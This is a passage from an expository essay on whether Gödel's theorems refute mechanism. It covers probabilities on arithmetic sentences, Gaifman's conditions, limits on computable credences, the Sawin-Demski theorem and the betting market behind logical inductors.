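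A mind that chose its beliefs at random would therefore almost certainly be inconsistent, but Hutton admits that minds do not choose at random. In a rejoinder in the same issue, Lucas added that people consider what they already believe when deciding whether to accept a proposition. The count is therefore weak evidence about real people. The preface paradox supports Hutton better, because the author it describes chooses every belief with care.

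Hutton also argued from Bayes' rule. He reasoned that if Lucas knows that he is consistent, then his credence in his own consistency is 1. Bayes' rule never lowers a credence of 1, so no argument could count against it, and a rational person should not hold any belief in that way. Hutton concluded that he did not know whether he was consistent, and that Gödel's theorems therefore have no implications for mechanism.

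Lucas doubted that Bayes' rule applies to a single proposition like this one, but his better answer was that knowledge does not require certainty. A person can know when the next train leaves by looking at the timetable, without checking that the train has not been derailed. This seems right, and it defeats Hutton's argument. But it also helps the mechanist, because if adequate reasons are enough for a person to know that a system is consistent, it is unclear why they should not be enough for a machine.

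### The formal system that remains inside the machine

Lucas could still say that the machine is a formal system whatever we count as its beliefs, because a program computes every credence. If the report "on day 12, the program gives G a credence of 0.97" is true, for example, a finite calculation confirms it, so PA can prove it. All the machine's accurate reports about its own credences are therefore theorems of PA. They are consistent if PA is, and a program can list them.

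This does establish a sense in which the machine corresponds to a consistent formal system. But a proof that the program gives G a credence of 0.97 is not a proof of G, just as an accurate record of a weather forecast is not a record of rain. If "producing G as true" means listing G among the reports, the machine cannot do it, and yet it can still believe G and bet on it. (A sentence about the machine's credence in that very sentence is a harder case.)

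A machine that learns from proofs also contains a formal system, because it needs a routine that lists the theorems of some system F. Logical inductors, for example, receive a growing list of theorems. Gödel's theorems apply to this routine, but they do not prevent the rest of the machine from believing G, the Gödel sentence of F.

A better objection is that mathematicians assert theorems without attaching probabilities to them, and other mathematicians rely on the results. A machine that only printed credences would model this poorly. The simplest remedy is to have it assert whatever it has proved in F, but then it never asserts G.

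We could also let the reasoner assert Con(F) when its evidence is good enough. The rule would have to admit Con(F) but not "the digit is not 7", so high credence alone could not be sufficient. Such a rule may be possible if, as Lara Buchak argues according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whether one should believe something depends on the kind of evidence as well as the credence. Suppose a bus has hit a parked car. We may have a credence of 0.9 that the bus was blue because a reliable witness saw it, or because 90% of local buses are blue, but only the witness seems to justify believing it outright.

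Suppose the machine has a rule of this kind and never retracts an assertion, and its assertions are consistent and closed under deduction. These assertions are then the theorems of a larger formal system, and Lucas's answer to Rogers is correct. The larger system has its own Gödel sentence, which the machine does not assert, although it may have high credence in that sentence too.

Lucas has a good argument about machines that never retract, but mathematicians sometimes publish a theorem and withdraw it when someone finds a gap in the proof. Nobody can tell in advance which theorems will survive. The theorems that mathematicians assert and never withdraw are therefore more like the lasting beliefs of Rogers's machine than like the output of a formal system.

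## Gaifman's probabilities on sentences and their limits

A program can assign numbers to sentences in any way, but the numbers are reasonable credences only if they are consistent with one another. Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, credit the philosopher Rudolf Carnap with the first programme for defining probabilities on the sentences of a formal language. Carnap's languages could state that a particular object has a property, but they had no words for "every" and "some". The logician Haim Gaifman, who also wrote about Gödel's theorem and mechanism, removed this restriction in *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964), which covers languages that have both words, including the language of arithmetic.

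### Coherence as a weighting of theories

A probability P on the sentences of arithmetic is coherent over PA if it meets two conditions:

- If PA proves A, then P(A) = 1.
- If PA proves that A and B are not both true, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Other familiar laws follow. "A or not A" is a theorem, so P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1. If PA proves that A implies B, then A and "not B" cannot both be true, so P(A) + P(not B) is at most 1. Therefore P(A) is at most P(B).

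We can also picture a coherent probability as a set of weights. A model of PA is any collection of objects, with operations for addition and multiplication, in which all the axioms hold. The natural numbers are one model. There are also nonstandard models, which contain the natural numbers plus extra elements larger than all of them. The sentences true in a given model form a complete theory, which contains every theorem of PA and, for each sentence, either that sentence or its negation.

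We can spread a total weight of 1 over the complete theories and let P(A) be the total weight of the theories that contain A. Every theory contains the theorems of PA, so those theorems get probability 1. No theory contains a contradiction, so contradictions get 0. If A and B are incompatible, no theory contains both, so P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a blog post on a related paper, explains that the weights should go to models rather than sentences because, if we weighted sentences directly, we could put all the weight on a contradiction.

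Gaifman proved that every coherent probability comes from a weighting of complete theories. This is not obvious, because the second condition covers only two sentences at a time and there are infinitely many theories to weigh. The proof in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* uses the fact that if no model of PA satisfies every sentence in an infinite set, some finite part of the set contradicts PA. Conditions on finitely many sentences are therefore enough for the infinite case.

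If PA's axioms are true, PA neither proves nor refutes its Gödel sentence G. So some complete theory contains PA and G, and another contains PA and "not G". If we give the first a weight of 0.97 and the second 0.03, then P(G) is 0.97. We could just as well choose weights that give P(G) any other value from 0 to 1. In a model of PA where G is false, some element codes a proof of G, but it is one of the extra elements, not an ordinary number. G is true because no ordinary number codes a proof of it, but PA's axioms don't exclude the model.

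Coherence does link the credences in related sentences. PA proves that G and Con(PA) are equivalent, so they have the same probability. If PA with Con(PA) as an extra axiom is consistent, then PA is too, so a coherent reasoner is at least as confident in the consistency of PA as in that of the larger system.

Coherence also creates a problem for the reply from credence, because a coherent reasoner, like the perfect Bayesian for whom Pólya's pattern never works, is already certain of whatever a finite calculation could confirm. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, describe coherent probabilities as the state of knowledge that a reasoner could reach by thinking forever. If a search through a billion derivations in PA would find no contradiction, the reasoner is already sure of that, so the search leaves its credence in Con(PA) unchanged. Coherence therefore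 allows any credence in G, but it also prevents the machine's calculations from serving as evidence for G.

### The Gaifman condition

One way to settle the credence in G is to add a rule for the word "every". The rule in Gaifman's 1964 paper is now known as the Gaifman condition:

P(every number has property A) = the limit, as n grows, of P(0, 1, …, n all have property A).

Suppose A(n) means that the n-th toss of a fair coin lands heads. The probability that the first n tosses all land heads is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the probability that every toss lands heads is 0.

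Coherence alone guarantees only half of the condition, even though every natural number has a name in the language of arithmetic and "every number has A" appears to mean only that 0 has A, 1 has A, and so on. "Every number has A" implies that the first n numbers have A, so its probability cannot exceed the limit of the probabilities of those finite statements as n grows. It can be lower, however, because some of the probability may lie on theories in which every ordinary number has A but an extra element lacks it. Gaifman and Snir consider only models whose objects are the ordinary numbers, so the condition holds automatically for them.

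G is such a case, because it states that no number codes a proof of G, and PA can prove this for each ordinary number. The probability that none of the first n numbers codes a proof of G is therefore 1 for every n. The limit is also 1, so the Gaifman condition requires P(G) = 1. The same argument gives P(Con(PA)) = 1.

This condition seems to be what the mechanist wants, but it also gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. The proof is by induction on the number of quantifiers ("for every number" and "for some number") in a sentence.

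1. Start with sentences that a finite calculation can settle. PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so coherence gives them probabilities of 1 and 0.
2. Suppose the claim holds for all sentences with k quantifiers, and take a sentence "every number has A" in which each instance A(0), A(1), … has k quantifiers. If the sentence is true, every instance has probability 1. Any finite number of them then have probability 1 together, and so the limit is 1.
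3. If the sentence is false, some number m lacks A, and A(m) has probability 0. From m onwards, the probability that the first n numbers all have A is 0, and so the limit is 0.
4. "Some number has A" is the negation of "every number lacks A", so its probability follows from the previous steps.

Any sentence of arithmetic is equivalent to one with all its quantifiers at the front, so these steps cover every case. A reasoner who met the condition would have been certain of the Riemann hypothesis when Riemann proposed it in 1859, and would never need to prove anything.

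No program produces such credences, and the language of arithmetic cannot even define them. This follows from a theorem of Alfred Tarski. Suppose some formula of arithmetic held of exactly the code numbers of true sentences. By diagonalisation, there would be a sentence L equivalent to the statement that the formula does not hold of L's code number. L would then be true if and only if it was not true, which is impossible. But if arithmetic could define P, "P(A) = 1" would be such a formula. As *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* points out, arithmetic can define truth for sentences with any fixed number of quantifiers, but not for all sentences at once. The theorem also rules out limit-computable credences, because arithmetic can define everything that is limit-computable.

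Gaifman and Snir knew this. They wanted to describe uncertainty about coin tosses and other empirical matters, with pure mathematics as a fixed background, so they required only that the probabilities of simple empirical sentences be definable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* objects that this removes the reason for including arithmetic in the language. The objection seems too harsh for a theory of statistics, which can reasonably take mathematics for granted, but it is right if the aim is to describe uncertainty about arithmetic itself.

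There is another reason not to impose the condition on a machine. Gaifman and Snir call it a kind of dogmatism to give a consistent sentence probability 0, because no later evidence can raise that probability. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) discuss the strong Cournot principle, which forbids this by requiring a positive probability for every sentence that is true in some model. They show that the principle conflicts with the Gaifman condition. For example, "not G" is true in some models of PA, but the condition gives it probability 0. A reasoner who could survey all the numbers would be right to rule out "not G", but a machine that has only failed to find a contradiction would not be justified in doing so.

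The Gaifman condition is more useful for empirical claims. Laplace's rule of succession never lets evidence confirm a universal claim, but this comes from the starting credences rather than from the condition. Suppose I think there is an even chance that a coin always lands heads, and otherwise I use Laplace's rule, which gives m heads in a row a probability of 1/(m + 1). After m heads, my credence that the coin always lands heads is

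0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5/(m + 1)) = (m + 1)/(m + 2).

After a billion heads, this is about 0.999999999. These credences satisfy the Gaifman condition. Hutter and colleagues prove in general that a probability can satisfy this condition and still let evidence confirm universal claims.

### Why no program computes coherent credences

If we drop the Gaifman condition and ask only for coherence, the credences become definable in arithmetic, but still no program can compute them. A program computes P if, given any sentence and any desired accuracy, it returns the sentence's probability to within that accuracy. If a program did this for some coherent P, we could use it to build a complete theory.

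1. List all the sentences of arithmetic as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on.
2. Approximate P(A₁) and P(not A₁) more and more closely until one of them is clearly above 0. This must happen, because they add up to 1. Keep whichever sentence it is, and call it B₁.
3. P(B₁ and A₂) and P(B₁ and not A₂) add up to P(B₁), which is positive, so at least one of them is positive. Approximate both until one is clearly above 0, and keep A₂ or "not A₂" accordingly.
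4. Go through the rest of the list in the same way, so that everything kept so far always has a positive probability together.

The procedure never has to establish that a probability is exactly 0, which no approximation could do. It also never keeps a set of sentences that contradicts PA, because a contradiction would come from finitely many of them, and coherence would give those sentences a joint probability of 0. The result is a consistent theory that contains PA and, for each sentence, either that sentence or its negation. A program can list the sentences of this theory, so they are the theorems of a formal system that decides every sentence. By Gödel's first theorem, no such system exists, so the program we started with doesn't exist either.

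Since P can't be computed, no program can give lower bounds that converge to it either, for example by reporting that a probability is "at least 0.6" and later "at least 0.7". P(A) is 1 − P(not A), so a lower bound for "not A" gives an upper bound for A. With both bounds converging to P(A), the program could compute P to any desired precision.

Tolerating small errors does not help either. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) applies an older result in logic to programs that answer questions. No program can answer "yes" to every theorem of PA and "no" to every sentence that PA refutes, even if it may answer "yes", "no" or "abstain" on the undecidable ones. Suppose a machine can report a definite credence in any sentence on any given day. If, on some day, it gave every theorem a credence above one half and every refutable sentence a credence of one half or less,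 we could turn its credences into such answers by reading those above one half as "yes" and the rest as "no". So on every day, the machine gives some theorem a credence of one half or less, or some refutable sentence a credence above one half, which is an error of at least one half.

The trouble comes from the strength of PA. Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, is decidable, meaning that a program can tell whether any given sentence is a theorem. Every sentence in its language can also be either proved or refuted, so a program can compute coherent credences by giving 1 to each theorem and 0 to every other sentence.

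Coherent credences for PA are possible if they need only be limit-computable. The trial-and-error construction that Chao and Seraji describe yields a limit-computable complete theory. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* combines several such theories into a weighted average. For example, we can build one theory starting from Con(PA) and another from its negation, then give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The average is coherent and limit-computable, and its credence in Con(PA) is 0.9. But a machine that approximates these credences has incoherent credences at every stage, even if they improve over time.

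The reply from credence required a machine's credences to obey the laws of probability "at least approximately", and that qualification is necessary. This does not give opponents of mechanism a new argument that people can be coherent and machines cannot. They would have to show that some person gives credence 1 to every theorem of PA, including theorems whose shortest proofs would take longer than a lifetime to read, and nobody comes close to this. Good mathematicians have even been confident of sentences that PA refutes, as Pólya was when he made his conjecture about prime factors.

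### Logical omniscience

Logical omniscience is the requirement to be certain of every logical consequence of what one knows. The usual defence of the probability laws seems to support this requirement. It holds that a person whose credences break the laws will accept a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. If my credence in a theorem is only 0.9, I should be willing to sell, for 90 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if the theorem is true. Since a theorem must be true, I am certain to lose ten cents.

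The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the Second World War, thought that probabilities could reasonably change through thinking alone. He called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". One of his examples was chess. The rules and the position determine whether White can force a win, but a player who analyses the position for another ten minutes may change their estimate of the chances without any new information from outside.

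L. J. Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of personal probability, raised the problem as a difficulty for his own theory in 1967. If someone has to bet on a remote digit of π, the theory seems to require them to compute it first, even when the computation would cost more than they could win. Good made a similar point when he argued that a rational person takes into account the time and effort that thinking requires. This explains why it may be sensible to remain ignorant of a theorem, but not what credence to have in it in the meantime.

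Ian Hacking proposed an answer in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, published the same year. He replaced logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. A mathematical falsehood may be possible in this sense until the person finds out that it is false. Hacking did not even require people to draw every simple inference, because someone may know A, and know that A implies B, without having inferred B.

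On this view, the argument from bets supports a weaker conclusion. If I have a credence of 0.7 in a sentence and 0.7 in its negation, I can see that I will lose money by betting on both. If I sell a bet on an unproved theorem, I will also lose money, but the buyer and I may both be unable to tell. It seems right to criticise only the first as irrational, since the second is more like losing a bet on a horse.

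Hacking's proposal fits how mathematicians behave, but it is hard to apply because it depends on what a person knows at a given moment and gives no precise account of that knowledge. A machine needs a definite rule for which implications its credences must respect.

### Gaifman's finite stock of sentences

Gaifman offered such a rule forty years after his first paper on the subject, in *Reasoning with Limited Resources and Assigning Probabilities to Arithmetical Statements* (2004). The laws of probability hold only over a finite stock of sentences, and a proof counts only if it can be made from sentences in the stock. In outline, the credences have to meet three conditions:

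- If the stock contains a proof of A, the credence in A is 1.
- If the stock contains a proof that A implies B, the credence in A is at most the credence in B.
- If the stock contains a proof that A and B are incompatible, the credence in "A or B" is the sum of the credences in A and in B.

Gaifman's example is the number 2⁶⁷ − 1. In 1644, the French friar Marin Mersenne included it in a list of numbers that he believed to be prime. In 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that it is

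193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

Let M be the sentence "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime". PA refutes M, so coherence over PA would have required Mersenne to give it a credence of 0. Gaifman's conditions are weaker. If Mersenne's stock contains M, "not M", "M or not M" and some simple facts about numbers, but no refutation of M, he may have a credence of 0.9 in M as long as his credence in "not M" is 0.1.

We now add the sentence C, which says that Cole's two numbers multiply to give 2⁶⁷ − 1, along with a short proof that C implies "not M". By the second condition, the credence in C can be no higher than 0.1. It should be tiny, since there is no reason yet to single out these two numbers. Someone then does the multiplication and adds each line of working to the stock, changing nothing else. The working is a proof of C, so the first condition raises the credence in C to 1. The second condition then raises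 the credence in "not M" to 1, and the third lowers the credence in M to 0.

A proof can also settle one of these sentences without the other. In 1876, Édouard Lucas proved that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime, but his method did not reveal its factors. A stock containing his proof requires credence 1 in "not M" but leaves the credence in C open. Mathematicians knew that any prime factor must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 134, so there were about 90 million candidates for the smaller factor. Someone who considered them equally likely would have had a credence of about one in 90 million in C, while being certain that some such sentence was true.

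A program can satisfy these conditions, unlike coherence over PA. A finite stock contains finitely many proofs, so a program can find them all and check a finite table of credences against them. The result about "yes" and "no" answers does not apply, because most theorems are not in the stock and have no credence.

The conditions also let the machine gain evidence for Con(F), which coherence had prevented. Suppose the stock contains Con(F), the sentence B, which says that a search through a billion derivations finds no contradiction, and a proof that Con(F) implies B, but not the billion steps that would prove B. The machine may then have a credence of 0.9 in Con(F) and 0.95 in B. When it carries out the search and finds no contradiction, Bayes' rule raises its credence in Con(F) to 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.947, as in the reply from credence. Pólya's pattern applies again because B is no longer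 certain in advance.

But Gaifman's conditions do not determine which credences to start from. Mersenne could have satisfied them with a credence of 0.9 in M, or 0.001. We could base the credence on how common primes are. Near 2⁶⁷, about one number in 46 is prime, which suggests a credence of 0.02. However, every prime factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 134, so none is smaller than 134. About one in five numbers of this size with no prime factor below 134 is prime, which suggests 0.2. The second estimate is better because it uses more information, but the three conditions do not require a machine to prefer it, or to use frequencies at all.

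Gaifman and Snir prove that if two reasoners give probability 0 to the same sentences, then under certain general conditions their credences will almost surely approach each other as empirical evidence grows. One could therefore answer that ordinary Bayesian theory has the same gap and that scientists manage anyway, because enough evidence brings their different starting credences together. But the theorem does not show that two machines that disagree about arithmetic will come to agree, because its framework gives the truths of arithmetic probability 1 from the start.

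Suppose that two machines have the same stock, but one has a credence of 0.97 in Con(PA) and the other 0.03. Suppose also that the second machine gives each new search an even chance of finding a contradiction if there is one. Ten fruitless searches will then raise its credence to about 0.97. This rise depends on the even chance, which is itself one of the machine's starting credences. A machine that expects any contradiction in PA to lie far beyond its reach can meet all of Gaifman's conditions, search for years without finding one, and still be almost certain that PA is inconsistent.

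## Whether a machine's credences can converge to the truth

A machine's starting credences would matter less if, whatever they were, it were sure to reach the truth eventually by continuing to calculate. *Non-axiomatic math reasoning with naive Bayes*, a forum post that its author later retracted, proposed a method meant to do this for every sentence of arithmetic. The author thought Gödel's limits would not apply "because we don't get proofs, only ever-stronger corroborations". The method does not work in general, but it works for Con(F) and Gödel sentences.

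### Multiplying the credences of instances

A universal sentence S, such as "for every x, x + 1 > x", has instances S(1), S(2), S(3) and so on, and a program can check each of them. The post treats the instances as independent, so the credence in S is the product of the credences in the instances:

P(S) = P(S(1)) × P(S(2)) × P(S(3)) × …

When the machine verifies S(1), it sets P(S(1)) to 1 and the product rises. If it finds a false instance, the product becomes 0. Its credence in a sentence of the form "some number has property A" instead falls with each number that turns out to lack A, then jumps to 1 if the machine finds a number that has it.

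For sentences with more quantifiers, the machine applies the method in layers. In one of the post's examples, "for every x there is a y such that y² ≤ x < (y + 1)²", the machine searches for a suitable y for each x and multiplies the resulting credences. The author expected such a machine to end up believing the axioms of PA and, if PA is consistent, Con(PA).

A commenter pointed out that the infinite product may be 0. If each unchecked instance has a credence of 0.99, the product for a thousand of them is about 0.00004, and for infinitely many it is 0. Checking instances does not help, because infinitely many always remain. The product is positive only if the credences in later instances approach 1 quickly enough. For example, if P(S(n)) is 1 − 1/(n + 1)², the credences are 3/4, 8/9, 15/16 and so on, and the product is 1/2. After k successful checks, the product rises to (k + 1)/(k + 2).

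The commenter also asked why a machine should be so confident about huge numbers before it has noticed the general rule. The author replied that the instances need not be independent. The machine can multiply P(S(1)) by the credence in S(2) given S(1), then by the credence in S(3) given both, and so on. This is reasonable, since a long run of successes is often a reason to expect another. But the conditional credences must still approach 1 fast enough to keep the product from approaching 0, and under Laplace's rule they do not.

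Another commenter noticed that the machine's credence in a true "some number" sentence first moves away from the truth, falling until the machine finds the number. The author answered that the same happens with false universal sentences. Some movement in the wrong direction is unavoidable. If credences only moved towards the truth, a program could decide every Π1 sentence by checking which way its credence first moved, and Gödel's first theorem rules that out.

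The same commenter asked whether the credences in undecidable sentences would oscillate forever. The author first said no, because the method does not rely on any one system of axioms, but then decided that some would and that the whole post was wrong. This concedes too much, because being undecidable in some system does not itself cause oscillation. Con(PA), for example, is undecidable in PA if PA's axioms are true, yet its credence need not oscillate.

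### A rule that trusts until refuted

The machine can follow a simple rule for all Π1 sentences. Each day, it tests the next number. If all k numbers so far have passed, its credence in the sentence is (k + 1)/(k + 2). If a number fails, the credence drops to 0 and stays there.

This rule converges to the truth because its credence in a true Π1 sentence approaches 1. It therefore converges for Con(F) and the Gödel sentence of F, for every formal system F. The crude program that keeps its credence in every Π1 sentence at 0.9 until it finds a counterexample ends up believing exactly the true ones, but its credence in them stays at 0.9.

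To apply the rule to Con(PA), a machine can list the derivations in PA and check whether each ends in a contradiction. Its credence in Con(PA) starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.9 after 8 derivations without a contradiction and 0.99 after 98. If PA is consistent, this credence never drops. The machine's credence in PA's Gödel sentence rises in the same way as it checks successive numbers and finds that none of them codes a proof of that sentence.

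But this success is easy to achieve, because the first 98 derivations on any natural list are trivial, such as a single axiom by itself. The figure of 0.99 therefore comes from the formula and hardly at all from evidence.

The rule can also give high credence to the consistency of an inconsistent system. Suppose we add Pólya's conjecture about prime factors to PA as an axiom. The new system is inconsistent, because PA can prove that the conjecture has a counterexample. Yet the rule's credence in the system's consistency goes through the same values as its credence in Con(PA) until the machine derives a contradiction, which will take a very long time. The number of derivations grows exponentially with their length, so if we list them by length, even a one-page derivation comes after more others than any computer could check. A mathematician who knew about the counterexample would reject the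 system at once.

We cannot solve this by telling the machine how long to wait. If a program could compute, for each Π1 sentence, a day by which any counterexample must have appeared, another program could decide every Π1 sentence by testing each one until that day, which is again impossible. The post's author accepted that no computable function could estimate how long the method would take.

Convergence also places no restriction on a machine's credence at any particular time. A machine could keep its credence in Con(PA) at 0.01 for the first 10¹⁰⁰ days before it starts following the rule, and its credence would still have the same limit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes an equally easy rule that works in the opposite direction. A machine following it gives every sentence a credence of 0 and changes this to 1 if it finds a proof. In the limit,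 exactly the provable sentences have a credence of 1, so if PA is consistent and the proofs are in PA, the machine's credence in Con(PA) stays at 0. According to the paper, the hard part is recognising patterns well before slow deduction can confirm them.

### Sentences with two quantifiers

The trusting rule works because one number is enough to refute a false Π1 sentence. Π2 sentences, such as "for every n there is a pair of primes greater than n that differ by 2", are harder. Finding more pairs never proves this sentence, because the pairs might stop, and a long gap never refutes it, because another pair might come later.

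A program can still partly succeed. Suppose it searches for larger and larger pairs, and sets its credence to 0.99 on days when it finds a new one and 0.01 on all other days. The sentence is true if and only if the credence is 0.99 on infinitely many days. But if the program keeps finding pairs forever, with gaps between the finds, the credence never settles. The post's method has a similar weakness. The machine's credence falls while it searches for a suitable y for some x, recovers when it finds one, and falls again during the next long search.

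No program can assign credences to all sentences each day so that its credence in each Π2 sentence converges to 1 if the sentence is true and to 0 if it is false. We can show this as follows.

1. By diagonalisation, there is a sentence D that PA proves equivalent to "after every day there is a later day on which the program's credence in D is below one half".
2. D is a Π2 sentence, because a mechanical test can determine the program's credence in D on any given day.
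3. If D is true, the credence is below one half on infinitely many days, so it does not converge to 1.
4. If D is false, there is a day after which the credence is never below one half, so it does not converge to 0.

The program therefore fails on D whether D is true or false. We could write a new program that treats D as a special case, but it would fail on another sentence constructed in the same way.

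Given this result, mechanism would be false if some person's credences converged to the truth on every Π2 sentence. But there is no evidence that anyone's do, and it is hard to imagine what such evidence would look like, since people, like machines, see only finitely many cases.

### The theorem of Sawin and Demski

A machine that comes to believe every true Π1 sentence, and whose credences are even slightly coherent, cannot stay undecided, with a credence near one half, about all the Π2 sentences it cannot get right. In July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski wrote up a proof of this result, which came from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2014) states their conclusion that such a machine must have arbitrarily low limiting credences in some short, true Π2 sentences.

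Three assumptions are enough to derive this conclusion:

- **Computable approximation.** A program gives each sentence a credence every day, and the credence in each sentence approaches a limit.
- **Belief in true Π1 sentences.** The limit is 1 for every true Π1 sentence.
- **Weak coherence.** If PA proves that A and B are not both true, their limits add up to at most 1.

If a machine's credence in every true Π1 sentence approaches 1, its credence in every false Π2 sentence must approach 0. For example, if the sentence about pairs of primes were false, there would be some number n with no pair above it. "There is no pair above n" would then be a true Π1 sentence, so the machine's credence in it would approach 1. Because this contradicts the sentence about pairs, the machine's credence in that sentence would approach 0. If the credences in all true Π2 sentences had limits above some fixed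 positive number, a program could use them to distinguish true Π2 sentences from false ones in the limit. As we have just seen, no program can do this, so the credences in some true Π2 sentences must have very low limits.

Diagonalisation gives an explicit example, a sentence E that PA proves equivalent to "the machine's credence in E is below 0.01 on infinitely many days".

1. Suppose E is false. Then there is a day k after which the credence in E is always at least 0.01.
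2. The statement that this is so is a true Π1 sentence, so its credence approaches 1.
3. That statement is incompatible with E, so by weak coherence the credence in E approaches 0. But it can't, because it is at least 0.01 on every day after k.
4. So E is true. Its credence is therefore below 0.01 on infinitely many days, and since it has a limit, the limit is at most 0.01.

The same argument works with a millionth in place of 0.01, and the sentence is hardly any longer. We can make the limit exactly 0 with a sentence that says "for every n there is a day after day n on which the credence in this sentence is below 1/n".

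Garrabrant and colleagues too describe the coherence involved as very weak. They present the theorem as a conflict with non-dogmatism, the requirement that a reasoner not hold extreme credences without a proof. The Gaifman condition also violates non-dogmatism, but only by making the reasoner certain of truths. In the theorem's case, the machine becomes certain that a true sentence is false.

### Coherence or certainty about Π1 sentences

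Garrabrant and colleagues point out that no program can assign credences that are fully coherent in the limit and that approach 1 for every universal sentence whose instances are all true.

This is true even if we consider only Π1 sentences. Suppose that a program did meet these conditions. We label its credence in a sentence H "low" when it falls to one third and "high" when it rises to two thirds, and keep each label until the credence reaches the other threshold. Since the credence has a limit, the label changes only finitely often. Let H be equivalent to "the label is low on infinitely many days".

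If the label eventually stays low, then "the label is low on every day after k" is a true Π1 sentence for some k. Its credence approaches 1, and it implies H, so by coherence the credence in H also approaches 1. But then the label becomes high. If the label eventually stays high, a similar Π1 sentence implies that H is false, so the credence in H approaches 0 and the label becomes low. Both cases are impossible, so no such program exists.

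A program can have either property if it gives up the other. Suppose it applies the trusting rule to Π1 sentences and gives every other sentence a credence of 0. It then comes to believe every true Π1 sentence and meets the three assumptions of the theorem above. But it also gives a credence of 0 to "some number is even", which PA proves.

A program can also approximate coherent credences if they need not approach 1 for every true Π1 sentence. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* mentions an example that Demski proposed in 2012. Roughly, a random process draws sentences one at a time, with short sentences more likely, and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept. The credence in A is the probability that A ends up in the resulting theory. Suppose the process starts with the axioms of PA and has a one in a thousand chance of drawing "not Con(PA)" first. If PA is consistent, so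 is PA with this sentence added, and the process keeps it. The limiting credence in Con(PA) is therefore at most 0.999.

A machine's credences must also have a limit, and *All Mathematicians are Trollable* explains that they may not if the machine updates on proofs by Bayes' rule. Suppose a machine has a credence of 0.5 in Con(PA) and 0.5 in B, a theorem of PA that it has not yet proved, and treats them as independent. Someone then shows it a proof that Con(PA) implies B. This rules out "Con(PA) and not B", which had a credence of 0.25, so the credence in Con(PA) falls to 0.25/0.75, or 1/3. If the machine sees similar proofs for other theorems, the credence falls to 1/5, then 1/9, and after ten proofs it is below 0.001.

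The proofs are all correct, but they give no reason to doubt Con(PA), because any sentence implies any theorem. Someone could choose other proofs to push the credence up again, and could keep it moving forever. *An Untrollable Mathematician* solves this with credences that also come from randomly drawn sentences. As long as a sentence is neither proved nor refuted, its credence cannot fall below the probability of drawing it next. The credences then converge whatever order the proofs come in.

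Whether it is worth giving up certainty about true Π1 sentences depends on the purpose of the credences. *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning* (Laurent 2013) started a mailing-list discussion in which Demski argued that the Gaifman condition seemed useless for describing uncertainty about mathematics. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter, who had defended the condition, replied that he wanted to model induction rather than uncertainty about unprovable truths. He saw his probabilities as an ideal to approximate, and thought any approximation should keep the condition at least for hypotheses of practical interest.

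Both positions are reasonable, since the condition is useful for empirical claims such as "all ravens are black". But the reply from credence requires only a high and justified credence in Con(F), which need not approach 1. A limit of 0.999 is high enough, and the remaining 0.001 is reasonable for a machine that has no proof of consistency. Coherence is harder to give up, because it lets evidence about one sentence affect the credence in another. Logical inductors are coherent in the limit but do not become certain of some true Π1 sentences.

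## How a logical inductor assigns credences

A coherent machine can start with almost any credences, and guaranteeing that they converge does not limit how long bad ones may last. In 2016 Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed a stricter test. They treat each credence as a price at which the machine must buy and sell bets, and require that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited money at these prices while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor is any computable sequence of credences that passes this test.

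The logical induction criterion is weaker than the usual betting argument, by which any reasoner who doubts a theorem is irrational. A machine fails the criterion only if some efficient strategy can go on profiting from its mistakes forever, so it can undervalue many theorems and still pass.

### The market and its traders

The machine works alongside a deductive process, a program that releases theorems of a formal system F day by day and never withdraws any. On day n, for example, the process might release every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. A "day" is a numbered step and can take as long as the calculations require.

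Each day, the machine also gives every sentence a credence, which we read as the price of a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. At a credence of 0.7, anyone can buy or sell a share for 70 cents. Someone who sells a share they do not own will owe $1 if the sentence is true.

A trader is a program that produces a set of orders each day to buy or sell shares of sentences. The number of shares in each order depends on the prices up to and including that day's. The trader must write its orders for day n within a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n³, so it gets more time each day, but usually not enough to find very long proofs. The orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so that a tiny change in price never causes a sudden jump in the number of shares.

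We judge a trader by valuing its holdings in every plausible world, because some sentences are undecidable in F and shares in them never pay out. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence and obeys the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". It is plausible on day n if every theorem released by then is true in it. A plausible world may still contain mistakes that the process has not yet exposed, such as a wrong answer to a long multiplication.

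A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, across all days and all worlds plausible on those days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the process releases this theorem on day 10, the trader has risked $4.50 by then. From that day on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader's holdings gain 50 cents a day without limit.

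A trader can also profit from sentences that F neither proves nor disproves. Suppose F proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process releases "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The test therefore also constrains credences in undecidable sentences such as Con(F).

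The logical induction criterion states that no trader computable in polynomial time exploits the market.

### Three prices that add up to 1.2

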